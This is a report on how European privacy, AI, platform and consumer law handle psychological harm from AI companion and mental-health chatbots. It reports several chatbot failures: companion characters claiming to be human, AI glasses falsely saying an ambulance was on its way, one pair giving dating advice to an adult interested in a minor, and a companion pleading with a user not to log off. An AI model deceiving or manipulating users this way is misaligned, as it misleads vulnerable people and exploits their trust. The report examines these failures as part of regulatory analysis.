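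Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, an American study, describes a much more demanding standard. When its researchers simulated psychiatric crises on Alongside and Sonar, two apps that schools provide, a real person called the test account's guardian within 15 minutes. Such a call could save a life, but it also passes on a child's health data, and some children need help because they can't talk to their parents. A European authority would have to weigh the benefit against these risks before recommending the standard.

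The AP's test is more than two years old, and companies have probably replaced most of the models behind the apps, so its results on crises should not be quoted as if they described the apps of December 2026. But the problem with disclosure has lasted on at least one platform. In November 2026 a second Character.AI character, playing Oscar Wilde, also told Phillips that it was human, although such a character is less likely to deceive anyone than one playing a therapist. A chatbot on another companion app, Nastia, said that it was "not quite human" and mentioned the technology behind it.

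Newer models have not made mental-health apps safe either. Common Sense Media found that these apps are often as unsafe as general chatbots. That comparison is useful because the AP tested only specialised apps, not general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Young people who feel stressed or lonely mostly turn to the general ones, according to Augeo's *De invloed van AI-chatbots op mentaal welzijn van jongeren* (2026), a Dutch factsheet for professionals.

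### What the AP did next

The AP called for more research into the risks, limits and benefits of chatbots for therapy. In April 2025 the MP Barbara Kathmann requested a government response to the report, according to the agenda of the parliamentary committee on digital affairs (Commissie Digitale Zaken, 2025). The junior minister responsible (Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025) replied on 21 August, six months after the test came out.

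The minister agreed that the privacy risks are great, because people are inclined and invited to tell chatbots very personal things. But the reply offered little help to the people who use these apps. The minister cited the transparency rules in the AI Act and the terms on which the government itself buys chatbots, which do not affect a lonely person who downloads a virtual friend. The minister also reported that no research was under way specifically on therapeutic chatbots in mental health care, although a group of Dutch health care institutions was testing language models for use in care more generally.

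The AP has since turned to other uses of AI. In October 2025 it compared the voting advice of four well-known chatbots with that of two established online voting tools. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user asked, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80%. If the AP repeated its test of companion apps with a similar standard of comparison and reported percentages, it could find out whether the apps have improved.

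It does not seem to have done so. *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the sixth edition of the regular report by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), is mainly about recruitment. In spring 2026 the AP and the Dutch consumer authority, the ACM (2026), consulted the public on new guidelines for chatbots, but these cover customer service and public information. Nieuws.nl's *ACM* (2026) reports that the ACM found on 30 November that such chatbots often fall short, but this finding also concerns help for customers and citizens, not companionship.

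The closest successor to the companion test is the AP's test of six pairs of glasses with a camera and a built-in AI assistant, published on 19 November 2026. In a simulated emergency, a tester asked one pair for advice on resuscitation. It replied several times that an ambulance was on its way, which was false and could lead someone not to call one. Another pair gave dating advice to an adult who said he was interested in a minor, according to Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026).

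The AP's roles as privacy regulator and coordinator of AI oversight complement each other here. As privacy regulator, it had already warned that filming bystanders with such glasses is almost always illegal. The GDPR is much less useful against the invented ambulance, but the AP could still warn about it as coordinator of AI oversight.

### Whether to name the products

The AP did not name the glasses either, and explained that it had tested only a sample. This reason has some merit, because publishing the names would single out nine companies and could make untested rivals look safe. A company can also update its chatbot the week after a test, while the bad result stays online for years.

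With the glasses, the AP partly avoided the problem by advising consumers not to buy any. Without such advice, a warning without product names is much less useful. A person who relies on a companion app cannot find out whether it is one of the nine, its maker can assume the criticism is about another app, and researchers cannot repeat the test on the same apps.

Other organisations do name the products they test. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which the European consumer organisation BEUC produced with a law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris, tested Replika, Character.AI and My AI. Two of the apps that Common Sense Media tested, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores during its study without notice or explanation, leaving more than three million users without support. Nobody has shown that the study was the reason. But their disappearance, like what happened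 to Replika's users in Italy, is a reason for an authority to think about existing users before it puts pressure on a company.

A reasonable compromise would be to send each company its transcripts, give it a few weeks to reply, and then publish the app's name with the date and version tested. This would also let the AP press for changes without a formal case, as Ireland's authority does in private talks with companies.

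### Warnings from Lower Saxony and France

On 1 October 2026 the data protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony, LfD Niedersachsen (2026), warned of the privacy risks of personalised advertising in AI chatbots. In January OpenAI had announced plans to put advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT, and two weeks before the warning the Cologne court had ruled against Snap's use of My AI chats for advertising.

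A German state authority mainly supervises organisations in its own state, and Ireland's authority supervises the biggest chatbot companies. Lower Saxony is therefore unlikely to be able to order OpenAI or Google to make changes, but it can warn people about a risk before they confide in a chatbot that carries advertisements. For companies, the Cologne judgment matters far more, although it is not yet final. Advertising is also only one way to exploit what people confide, since a chatbot without advertisements can still use what a lonely user has told it to keep them talking.

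The French authority, the CNIL, studied users instead of products by commissioning a survey of young people. The survey covers how many young people confide in AI, while the Dutch study covers how apps sold for that purpose respond in a crisis. Neither measured whether anyone's mental health got worse. To find that out, an authority or a university would have to follow users for months, preferably with usage data from the companies.

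### What a warning can change

The Dutch test attracted press coverage and led an MP to ask for a government response, but no company seems to have publicly changed a product because of it, which is unsurprising since none was named. Companion apps made their larger changes after stronger pressure. Luka added an age gate after the Garante's order, and Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chats after American lawsuits.

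It is hard to tell whether the warning affected users. NL Times' *Quarter of young Dutch AI-users share more with chatbot than friends, family* (July 2026) reported on a survey of about 1,100 members of an opinion panel aged 16 to 34. Of those who use AI, 51% discuss personal matters such as dating and mental health with a chatbot, and 23% tell it more than they tell friends and family. There are no comparable figures from before February 2025 to show whether the warning reduced these shares. Advice to avoid chatbots also has limited force for people who use them because they have nobody else to talk to.

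Warnings can also help lawmakers. On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would require companies to avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). It is unclear whether the Dutch test influenced the proposal. Roeingh asks how a company could test for harm that appears only over time. The AP's method does not solve this problem, because a few test messages cannot show how a relationship develops.

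The Dutch test may be of most practical use in GDPR cases. A European authority has now published evidence of bad replies in a crisis, so a company that writes an impact assessment for a companion app can no longer plausibly claim that nobody foresaw them. An authority could ask what the company did about that evidence, and treat an assessment that ignores it as inadequate.

The AP could ask this itself. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said when the test came out that privacy law requires apps to be open about what happens to the sensitive information users share. If any of the nine companies did not meet that requirement and had no establishment in the EU, the AP could have acted on its own, as the Garante did against Luka. The AP does not seem to have announced any such investigation.

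## Has privacy law become the way to regulate psychological harm

In Europe, privacy law has become the fastest way to act against a chatbot company whose product seems to endanger users' mental health. It works fairly well for keeping children out of services meant for adults. So far it has done almost nothing about how a chatbot treats an adult who has come to depend on it.

### The cases compared

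The table applies three tests to each case: whether fear of psychological harm prompted it, whether such harm formed part of the legal finding, and whether the remedy changed the behaviour that caused the harm, meaning the chatbot's replies or the features that keep people talking.

| Case | Started by fear of such harm? | Harm in the legal finding? | Behaviour changed by the remedy? | Outcome and status, December 2026 |
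|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, Italy | Yes | Partly, for minors | Access only, after a total block | €5 million fine and orders; court challenge pending when the Garante announced the fine |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Partly, for children | Marginally | Access only | €15 million fine annulled; 2023 orders unaffected |
| Character.AI, Italy | Probably | None published | Access and profile settings only | €158,000 fine and orders; company bankrupt, sale awaiting approval |
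| Unnamed app, Belgium | Yes, if it is Chai | No | No | Reprimand and order; time to appeal still running |
| Talks on AI training, Ireland | No | No finding | No | Voluntary commitments; talks continue |
| Grok images, Ireland | Partly, for the people shown | None yet | None yet | Inquiry open |
| My AI, Britain | No, mainly by concern for children's data | Only as a risk to assess | Slightly | Closed without a penalty |
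| My AI, Germany | Partly | No | No, only advertising | Ban on using chats for advertising without explicit consent; not final in mid-October |
| Snapchat, Netherlands | Yes | None yet | None yet | Lawsuit pending, with no demand about My AI |
| Nine companion apps, Netherlands | Yes | No legal finding | None known | Public warning, no enforcement |

Fear of psychological harm helped start six of the ten cases, and probably two more. Yet no authority or court has found that a company broke the law by damaging an adult's mental state.

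The Replika case comes closest to using privacy law to regulate psychological harm. The Garante wrote that Luka had exposed minors to "significant personal risks that the legislation in question is intended to limit", and it counted replies unsuited to their psychological development among those risks. It therefore treats unsuitable replies as a data protection matter, at least when children receive them. However, it penalised Luka for lacking a safeguard rather than for the replies themselves. It also wrote that the replies clashed with the protection owed to "all vulnerable individuals", but made no finding about vulnerable adults.

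The remedy against Replika is also hard to classify. While the 2023 block lasted, the app could neither harm nor comfort anyone in Italy. The conditions for lifting it were mostly about information and access. To get the block lifted, Luka also volunteered to end sexual conversations in Italy, which would have been a real change in the app's behaviour. The Garante therefore gained influence over the product beyond what it had ordered.

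In the ChatGPT case, the remedy (age checks) came more than a year before the finding, which was mostly about whether teenagers could make a valid contract.

Character.AI's behaviour towards minors changed a great deal, but through the company's own ban on open-ended chats, which the Garante had not ordered.

In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company attributes its bankruptcy to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A fine of €158,000 can only have been a small part of those. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) points to lawsuits by families whose teenagers had died by suicide or harmed themselves.

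In Britain, Snap gave parents a switch that turns My AI off. The switch can end a child's reliance on the chatbot, but only if a parent notices the reliance.

### Why authorities turned to privacy law

The Garante was using privacy law to protect children before it dealt with any chatbot. In January 2021, after the death of a ten-year-old girl, it stopped TikTok from using the data of people whose age the company could not verify. In a speech, Ghiglia (2025), a member of the Garante's board, cited that order and the Replika ban as measures to protect children online. He criticised online environments "designed to maximize their engagement without fully considering their well-being". A month earlier he had taken part in the decision to fine Luka, Replika's developer, but that decision contains no finding about engagement.

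The TikTok order led the company to remove more than 500,000 accounts of Italian children under 13 by May 2021, according to a headline in Garante Privacy's *Press Room*. The authority already had that experience, a staff and a set of powers when companion chatbots appeared, which gave it a head start in regulating them.

The Garante could also act quickly. It restricted ChatGPT ten days after the bug that exposed users' data, and in January 2025 it blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek two days after announcing a request for information. Only the first steps are this quick, however, and the three Italian cases took between 19 and 26 months to reach a fine.

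Foreign companies cannot escape the GDPR by staying out of Europe, which matters because most of the companies in these cases are American. Even when it annulled OpenAI's fine, the Tribunale di Roma wrote that people in the Union must not receive less protection because a company has no establishment there. It objected to which authority had decided the case.

In October 2025 the Garante ordered an immediate stop to Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude images of real people. It used the GDPR to demand safeguards in proportion to the risk. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) notes that the relevant provisions of the EU's AI Act were not yet in force, and that Italy had given its cybersecurity agency the power to punish breaches of them. The case is the best evidence that privacy law has served as a substitute for other regulation, because the Garante acted on a harm for which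 lawmakers had already chosen another regulator.

Some scholars would not call data protection law a substitute for other regulation. *From Privacy to Infrastructure Regulation* argues that it resembles the regulation of public utilities. On this view, privacy is an individual's right to keep others out, while data protection sets the conditions under which a whole system may collect and use data. Such a regulator could properly ask what a companion app does with the things people confide in it. The argument justifies attention to the system, but utility regulators also have standards to apply, such as those for clean water, and nobody has written a comparable standard for conversation.

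Orders have also changed products without a final penalty. In the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), Christakis attributes ChatGPT's new privacy notice, training opt-out and age checks to the Italian block, and OpenAI's move to Europe to wider regulatory pressure. "None of that would have happened on a voluntary basis," he writes. This claim is too strong for the move to Europe, since OpenAI had incorporated its Irish subsidiary six days before the block, but it is much more convincing for the age checks, which OpenAI introduced only in Italy.

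### What the cases leave out

The three Italian fining decisions contain findings on legal bases, privacy notices, a data breach, an information campaign, an impact assessment, an EU representative, age checks and default settings. A company could fix nearly all of these problems, except those with age checks and default settings, by writing, publishing or sending a document. Having to write down why it trains on intimate conversations may lead a company to decide against it, but a user who talks to a chatbot until four in the morning will notice no difference from such documents.

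Adults who become dependent are mentioned in the Garante's concerns about Replika and in the Dutch test of companion apps, but not afterwards. In forthcoming work, Phillips and her colleagues describe their position in terms that privacy law hardly uses, arguing that companion services are a form of non-consensual experimentation on people. A user can agree to every use of their data without agreeing to be part of an experiment. Anyone running a medical trial would have to say how they monitor the participants and when they would stop the trial, but the GDPR does not explicitly require either.

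Few of the penalties are secure. The three Italian fines total €20.16 million, and the annulled one makes up 74% of that. Luka challenged its fine. The remaining fine, €158,000 for Character.AI, is now a claim against a bankrupt company unless the company has already paid.

Luka's fine is probably less vulnerable to a court challenge than OpenAI's was. Under the Rome court's reasoning, setting up a European establishment after the final decision does not help a company contest its fine. Luka would have to prove that it had a Dutch establishment before then, a claim the Garante did not accept.

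Outside Italy, the investigations into ChatGPT's launch produced even less. Christakis lists inquiries in Spain, Poland and several German states, and at least five complaints in France. Shortly after the Italian fine, an official from another country's authority told him that its decision on OpenAI was ready and would appear very soon, but it had still not appeared fifteen months later.

### Was OpenAI's fine the only one?

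The subtitle of Christakis's article, "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors", gives the wrong number of fines if it refers to generative AI in general. The Garante announced Luka's fine in May 2025, ten months before the article, and Luka's chatbot Replika runs on a generative language model. The fine for Character.AI came in July 2026, after the article appeared.

The text makes the narrower claim that the OpenAI decision is the only final one about the period when generative AI was launched to the public. It dates ChatGPT's launch period from November 2022 to March 2023. But the Replika decision covers that service as it stood on 2 February 2023, within that period. The claim therefore holds only if it is limited to the launch of ChatGPT or to products that were new at the time, which Replika was not.

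Christakis also correctly writes that no other European authority had published a final decision on breaches from ChatGPT's launch period. Luka's fine does not contradict this, because the same authority fined both Luka and OpenAI. Christakis is right, too, that the OpenAI fine was Europe's first for generative AI. The broad version of the claim suggests that privacy enforcement against chatbots has disappeared, but two fines on companion chatbots still stand.

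### The law of everything

Purtova's *The law of everything* (2018) is the best-known warning about asking too much of data protection. Information can count as personal data because of its content, its purpose or its effect on someone. Purtova argued that as sensors and analytics spread, almost any information will meet that definition. The GDPR's demanding duties would then apply to everything and become "well-meant but impossible to maintain".

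In 2018 Purtova considered the broad definition of personal data unproblematic and even welcome. For the future, she proposed dropping the distinction between personal and other data, letting all data processing trigger some protection, and working out how to scale that protection.

A 2023 reply, *Exploring the Tenability of the GDPR Becoming the 'Law of Everything'*, argues that the concept of personal data is broad but has limits. This disagreement matters little for chatbots, because what a logged-in user types about their own life is personal data under any interpretation. Authorities therefore did not have to broaden the definition to apply the GDPR to Replika.

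The authorities are stretching the list of harms that count as data protection harms. If a distressing chatbot reply counts because software used personal data to produce it, so does a distressing film recommendation or a cruel match on a dating app. Purtova's concern about a regime that nobody can maintain then applies to the authorities. They would need psychologists to judge the replies, long-term data to judge dependence, and some way to choose among thousands of services. The Dutch authority examined nine apps and still could not say whether any of them had made a user dependent.

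*GDPR in a Metaversal World* discusses the GDPR as both a "law of everything" and a "law of nothing", and describes how poorly Article 9 covers data about emotions and mental states. Both problems arise with chatbots. The GDPR applies to every message a user sends, but "I feel empty without you" is not obviously health data under Article 9, even though it may be very revealing.

### A child and an adult

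Suppose a 12-year-old signs up for a companion app whose terms of service only allow adults. The app does not ask her age. When she tells the chatbot she is 12, it keeps flirting with her.

Privacy law is well suited to protecting children from harmful chatbot replies. An official can open a test account, claim to be 12 and save the replies in one afternoon. The Italian Garante's reasoning on Replika provides grounds for finding a breach. The authority can then order an age check by a deadline and test the service again, as the Garante did with Replika's developer, Luka. The authority does not have to prove that a child was harmed. The rule is meant to prevent a dangerous situation, and an outsider can check whether that situation still exists.

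Suppose a 45-year-old man, recently divorced, talks to a companion chatbot for three hours every night. The company relies on its contract with him as the legal basis for processing his messages to produce replies, and it has asked for his explicit consent to use what he says about his health. Its privacy notice is short and clear. It shows him no advertisements, does not train models on his chats and lets him delete any stored memory. Over a year he stops seeing his friends, and he panics when the service is down.

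A breach is hard to find here. Data minimisation might limit how long the company keeps its memories of him, but he wants it to keep them. He can withdraw his consent at any time but doesn't want to. The GDPR restricts purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but a friendly reply is hardly a decision about him. He is satisfied, so he will not complain, and an official with a test account would see a kind and attentive chatbot.

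It is also uncertain whether anyone should intervene, because the man might be lonelier without the app. The law can settle the question by age for the child, but for the man someone has to decide when comfort has turned into harm, and an authority trained in data protection is not especially qualified to do that.

### Fairness, design and impact assessments

Three parts of the GDPR might still help the user. One is the fairness principle, which bars "unjustifiably detrimental" processing. An authority would have a good case if the company timed messages to reach him when he is loneliest, or tested which sad phrases from the chatbot stop him from logging off. The evidence would be in the company's experiments and performance targets, which the authority can demand.

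The fairness principle could also apply to chatbots that claim to be human. In the Replika case, the Garante treated a misleading passage in a privacy notice as a breach of fairness as well as transparency. A chatbot that claims to be human while collecting someone's confidences misleads them more seriously. When Phillips asked several companion chatbots in November 2026, one on Nastia answered that it was "fully flesh and blood" and one on Kindroid said it was human, "mostly". Pi replied that it was an AI.

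But the man in the example knows that he is talking to software, and the company does not trick him. If he depends on the chatbot only because he enjoys talking to it, it is difficult to say whether "unjustifiably" applies. The company would argue that it provides the service he pays for.

Article 25's duty of data protection by design requires measures that put the data protection principles into effect and protect users' rights under the law. EDPB guidelines that the Garante quotes define safeguards broadly, as "any method or means that a controller may employ in the processing", and ask companies to consider children and vulnerable groups. An order not to use stored memories of distress in messages that urge a user to come back would fit Article 25, since it governs a use of data. An order to end every conversation after an hour would be much harder to justify under that article, even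 if it did more good.

Impact assessments are the most practical of the three, because the company has to produce the evidence itself. Article 35 already requires companies to seek users' views where appropriate and to review an assessment when the risk changes. Snap acknowledged that My AI might leave teenagers lonelier, an admission no regulator could have obtained from a test account. The case also showed the method's limits, since the ICO accepted the assessment even though none of Snap's published safeguards was designed for that risk.

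The duties would work better together than they have separately. An authority could require a companion chatbot company to measure heavy use and signs of distress, treat exploitation of the results as unfair, and order changes to the features responsible. That would cover manipulative design, but probably not harmless-looking conversations that slowly replace a person's other relationships. No authority has brought such a case against a chatbot company, so even this limited use of the law remains untested in court.

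### What protection costs in privacy

Each of these remedies requires the company to learn more about its users, which is awkward for a law meant to limit exactly that.

A company must check every user's age to find the children. On My AI in Britain, that would mean checking roughly 87 adults for every 13 teenagers. A service with a smaller share of young users would have to check more adults for each teenager. Asking users to type a date of birth is a small burden on adults, but it stops few children. Requiring a selfie or an identity document stops more children, but it can also link a real person to their most private conversations.

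To address this, the EU is working on tools that Mancino says would let people prove they are over 18 without giving their name or full date of birth. If a separate service provides the proof and the chatbot company receives only a yes or no, users give up much less privacy. The company still cannot tell who uses the phone afterwards, and proof of adulthood does not help a service that admits 16-year-olds and wants to treat them differently.

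The Garante's own solution to shared phones and false birthdays is more intrusive. It wanted Replika to react to clear signs that a user is a child, which requires software to check intimate conversations for mentions of things like homework or a bedtime. Teachers and parents will also trigger this check. The check need not collect new data, because the software already processes each message to write a reply. But it creates a new inference about the user, which the company should discard once it has asked about the user's age.

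Looking for distress goes further, because it involves inferring something about a person's mental health. In May 2026 the Garante warned the company Myndoor that an add-on for the workplace messaging services Slack and Teams might break privacy law (Orlando and Zampone 2026, *Diritto e nuove tecnologie*). The tool detects workers' emotions and psychological stress levels from their language.

A chatbot that checks for signs that users are suicidal performs much the same analysis as software that scores workers' stress, but on far more personal text. An employer can use a stress score against a worker, who can hardly refuse to be scored, whereas a chatbot can detect despair and immediately offer a helpline without telling anyone. That is a good reason to treat the two cases differently. Article 9 does not make this distinction, so a company that wants to protect its users has to hope that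 a data protection authority will.

How a company responds to an alert matters more than whether it checks users for signs of crisis. Suppose a chatbot has a million daily users, one in 1,000 of whom is in crisis, and its software catches 90% of those users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 people in crisis and 9,990 who are not, so only about one alert in 12 would be right. Showing a helpline to 9,990 people who don't need it does little damage, but calling their families or the police would do a great deal of damage and lead others to hide how they feel.

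Keeping the alerts is risky even if nobody acts on them. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) raised the question of what would happen to millions of private conversations when Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. The company reportedly also held risk scores for some users. A list of people whom software had flagged as suicidal would be more sensitive than most of the chats it was based on. For ordinary crisis detection, a company can avoid creating such a list by checking each conversation as it happens, offering help immediately and storing only totals. An authority could still use those totals to see how often users are in distress and whether the chatbot responds.

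## Which other laws and regulators cover the same harm

The GDPR offers little to an adult who has come to depend on a chatbot. Other EU laws deal more directly with manipulation, addictive design and defective products, but none of those in force is specifically about AI companions. Negreiro and Anaç made this point in May in *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (2026), written for the European Parliament's research service. Since then, the European Commission has proposed two laws that would partly fill the gap.

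### Two bans in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, prohibits a short list of practices in Article 5. Two of the bans could apply to companion chatbots:

- Article 5(1)(a) bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.
- Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that distorts behaviour, with the same risk of harm, by exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

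Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to a guide from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. Penalties for breaking them took effect on 2 August 2025, with a maximum of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, compared with 4% under the GDPR. National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans and can order a company to change a product or take it off the market. None of them seems to have announced a case against a companion chatbot.

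The Commission published guidelines on the bans in February 2025. They are not binding, but Paul, Weiss expects authorities and courts to find them persuasive (*European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*).

### A companion that begs its user to stay

Suppose a woman tells her companion at midnight that she is going to bed. It replies that it can't bear to be alone and begs her to stay, and she talks to it for another hour. To show a breach of Article 5(1)(a), an authority would have to establish four things:

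1. The technique was purposefully manipulative or deceptive. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, the guidelines cover techniques that objectively aim to influence behaviour, but may exclude merely incidental manipulation. BEUC adds that the purpose depends on the product's intended use, not on what the developer had in mind. A single plea that the model picked up from romantic fiction is probably incidental. A plea that the company tested and kept because it lengthened conversations is not.
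2. It appreciably impaired her ability to make an informed decision. She knows what time it is and that she is talking to software. The authority would have to argue that guilt can impair a decision as much as false information can. BEUC supports this view, observing that users may be aware of a deception and still struggle to resist it.
3. She made a decision that she would not otherwise have made. Nobody can know this about one user on one night. But if the company had shown the plea to half its users, its records would reveal how much longer they stayed than the other half.
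4. The decision caused her significant harm or was reasonably likely to. One late night is not enough. Months of lost sleep and abandoned friendships could be.

A single plea from a chatbot would not meet this test, but a company could well meet it if it made its chatbot plead as a matter of policy and had evidence that heavy users were getting worse.

The fourth element, significant harm, is the hardest to prove. The AI Act does not require the harm to be physical. Recital 29 mentions psychological health alongside physical health and financial interests, and includes harm that accumulates over time. BEUC nevertheless writes that the requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological harm, and it wants the law to recognise emotional manipulation without a "prerequisite of physical harm". Krook accepts that the Act covers accumulated harm but doubts that it will prevent the slow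 harm done by long conversations.

Article 5(1)(b) would be easier to apply if the user were 14, or an adult with a long-term mental illness that amounts to a disability, because it requires neither a manipulative technique nor an impaired ability to make informed decisions. It is harder to apply to a healthy man who has just divorced. BEUC concludes that loneliness falls outside the list of vulnerabilities, although lonely people are among those companion apps target most. A lawyer could argue that isolation is a "specific social situation", but the recital's examples, extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority, are quite different from the aftermath of a divorce.

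### Telling users that it is a machine

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that the amendments that postponed other parts of the Act did not change that date. The same market surveillance authorities enforce the duty, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

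In November 2026, three months after the duty took effect, the companion characters told Phillips they were human. Their makers could argue that a label on the screen had already informed users. Article 50 requires clear information by the first interaction at the latest, but does not specify what happens if the chatbot later claims to be human. An authority could reasonably hold that information is not clear if the product contradicts it.

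A label disclosing that a companion chatbot is software would do little for a user who already knows this. Krook cites evidence that such labels can even increase users' trust in an AI system.

### When a chatbot is a search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These duties mention mental well-being more directly than any duty in the GDPR does. On 31 August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including those to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being.

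It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT the DSA designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million, but many conversations involve no web search. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging service. However, OpenAI must also assess "related systems", and they see a case for treating the chat function as one. The protection of dependent users depends on that argument, because people confide in the chat rather than in the search function.

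If the chat function is included, the Commission could require changes to features that damage users' well-being and fine OpenAI up to 6% of its turnover. OpenAI must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data on systemic risks. With that data, the researchers could study heavy users over several months, which was not possible in the Dutch tests.

Most companion apps are far too small for these duties. Replika is probably not even an ordinary online platform under the DSA, because its private chats don't publish anything. Character.AI plausibly is one, because it has shared characters and a social feed. Online platforms open to minors must keep minors safe, unless the company is very small. The European Commission (2026) told Parliament that its guidelines on this duty include safeguards for certain AI features.

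The campaign group CCDH (2026) wants the EU to clarify that the DSA applies to all chatbots, and to add "online chatbots" as a separate category when it reviews the law in 2027. A new category would end the argument about search engines, but it would only help users of small apps if it included duties for services with fewer than 45 million users.

### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans companies from misleading consumers or putting undue pressure on them. National consumer authorities and courts enforce it. They could, for instance, act against a therapy app that puts up a paywall while a user is in distress, even if the app handles the user's data properly. But the directive protects people's "transactional decisions", a term that applies more clearly to buying something than to spending another hour in conversation.

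On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes a clarification that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. Consumer law would then cover the woman's extra hour even if she paid nothing for it.

Several other provisions are relevant to companions:

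- Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It would apply to every company that sells to consumers, of any size, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).
- A blacklist would prohibit ten practices outright. One is repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision. On a generous reading, this includes begging a user who has said goodnight, though the drafters probably had cancelled subscriptions in mind.
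- Article 5(3) would protect consumers in "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair their judgment. Unlike the list in the AI Act, this could include grief or a divorce.
- Article 17 would cover features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, streaks and certain AI interactions. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese report on a leaked draft, describes the last group as AI that simulates relationships to prolong use.

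None of these provisions requires proof of significant harm, so an authority could act against the midnight plea much more easily than under the AI Act. The Commission could investigate the most widespread infringements itself and impose fines of up to 6% of turnover.

The weak point is Article 17, which mostly requires companies to provide an off switch. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), written by a staff member of the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), compares this to cookie banners. It reports that the Commission considered having addictive features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that users opt in. People who answer such consultations are not typical consumers,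 so this figure is weak evidence of public opinion.

An off switch works better for autoplay than for a companion chatbot's affection, because the people who depend most on that affection are the least likely to turn it off. But many adults want affection from the product, and turning it off by default would inconvenience all of them to protect some. Domínguez de Olazábal also warns that companies may cite the switch as a defence against the ban on manipulation. Lawmakers could prevent this with one sentence stating that a feature can be unlawful even if users can turn it off.

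### Stricter rules for minors

The proposed KIDS Act would go further for children. Tech commissioner Henna Virkkunen said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the proposed KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

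Article 14 would ban designs likely to make minors emotionally dependent. As Roeingh explains, it would also prevent chatbots from using by default what a minor had told them in earlier conversations, except where necessary for safety. Companies would have to assess the risks before launch, and all but the smallest would have to keep monitoring them afterwards. Social networks and games could not activate a chatbot automatically or display it prominently. The same duties would apply to general chatbots and companion chatbots.

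The memory rule is promising because an official can check it with a test account, as the Garante did with age gates. It limits a use of data to prevent dependence, which no authority has yet done under the GDPR. The safety exception will be awkward to apply because if a child mentions suicide, the chatbot should still remember it the next day, so the company has to store and sort the conversations that the rule is supposed to make it forget. Roeingh also points out that Article 14 does not expressly cover training, although training can make a model agreeable and human-like.

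Parliament and the Council must still approve both proposals. The Digital Fairness Act would not apply until 12 months after it enters into force.

### Suing over a defective chatbot

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for injury caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. Injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", so a user's diagnosed depression could qualify, but not merely being upset.

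Under the directive, claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult. These powers would matter in a case about a chatbot because the company holds the logs and test results.

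Companies, however, have a good argument that a chatbot's bad reply is only information, not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The tip had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive's recitals also state that information is not a product. A user could respond that generating replies is the software's function, whereas a newspaper carries advice written by someone else. The user's argument seems stronger, especially for a companion chatbot designed to plead, but no court has decided the point under the new rules.

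Replika and Character.AI were on the market before December 2026, so the older, less generous rules will apply to them unless a later version has changed so much that it counts as a new product.

The laws and proposals would allow measures that a data protection authority cannot order:

| Law | What it adds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Withdrawal of a manipulative chatbot, however lawfully it uses data | In force |
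| AI Act, Article 50 | Disclosure that the user is talking to AI | In force |
| Digital Services Act | Audits, researchers' access and measures to protect mental well-being | In force; strictest duties for ChatGPT due by January 2027 |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | An end to misleading or aggressive selling | In force |
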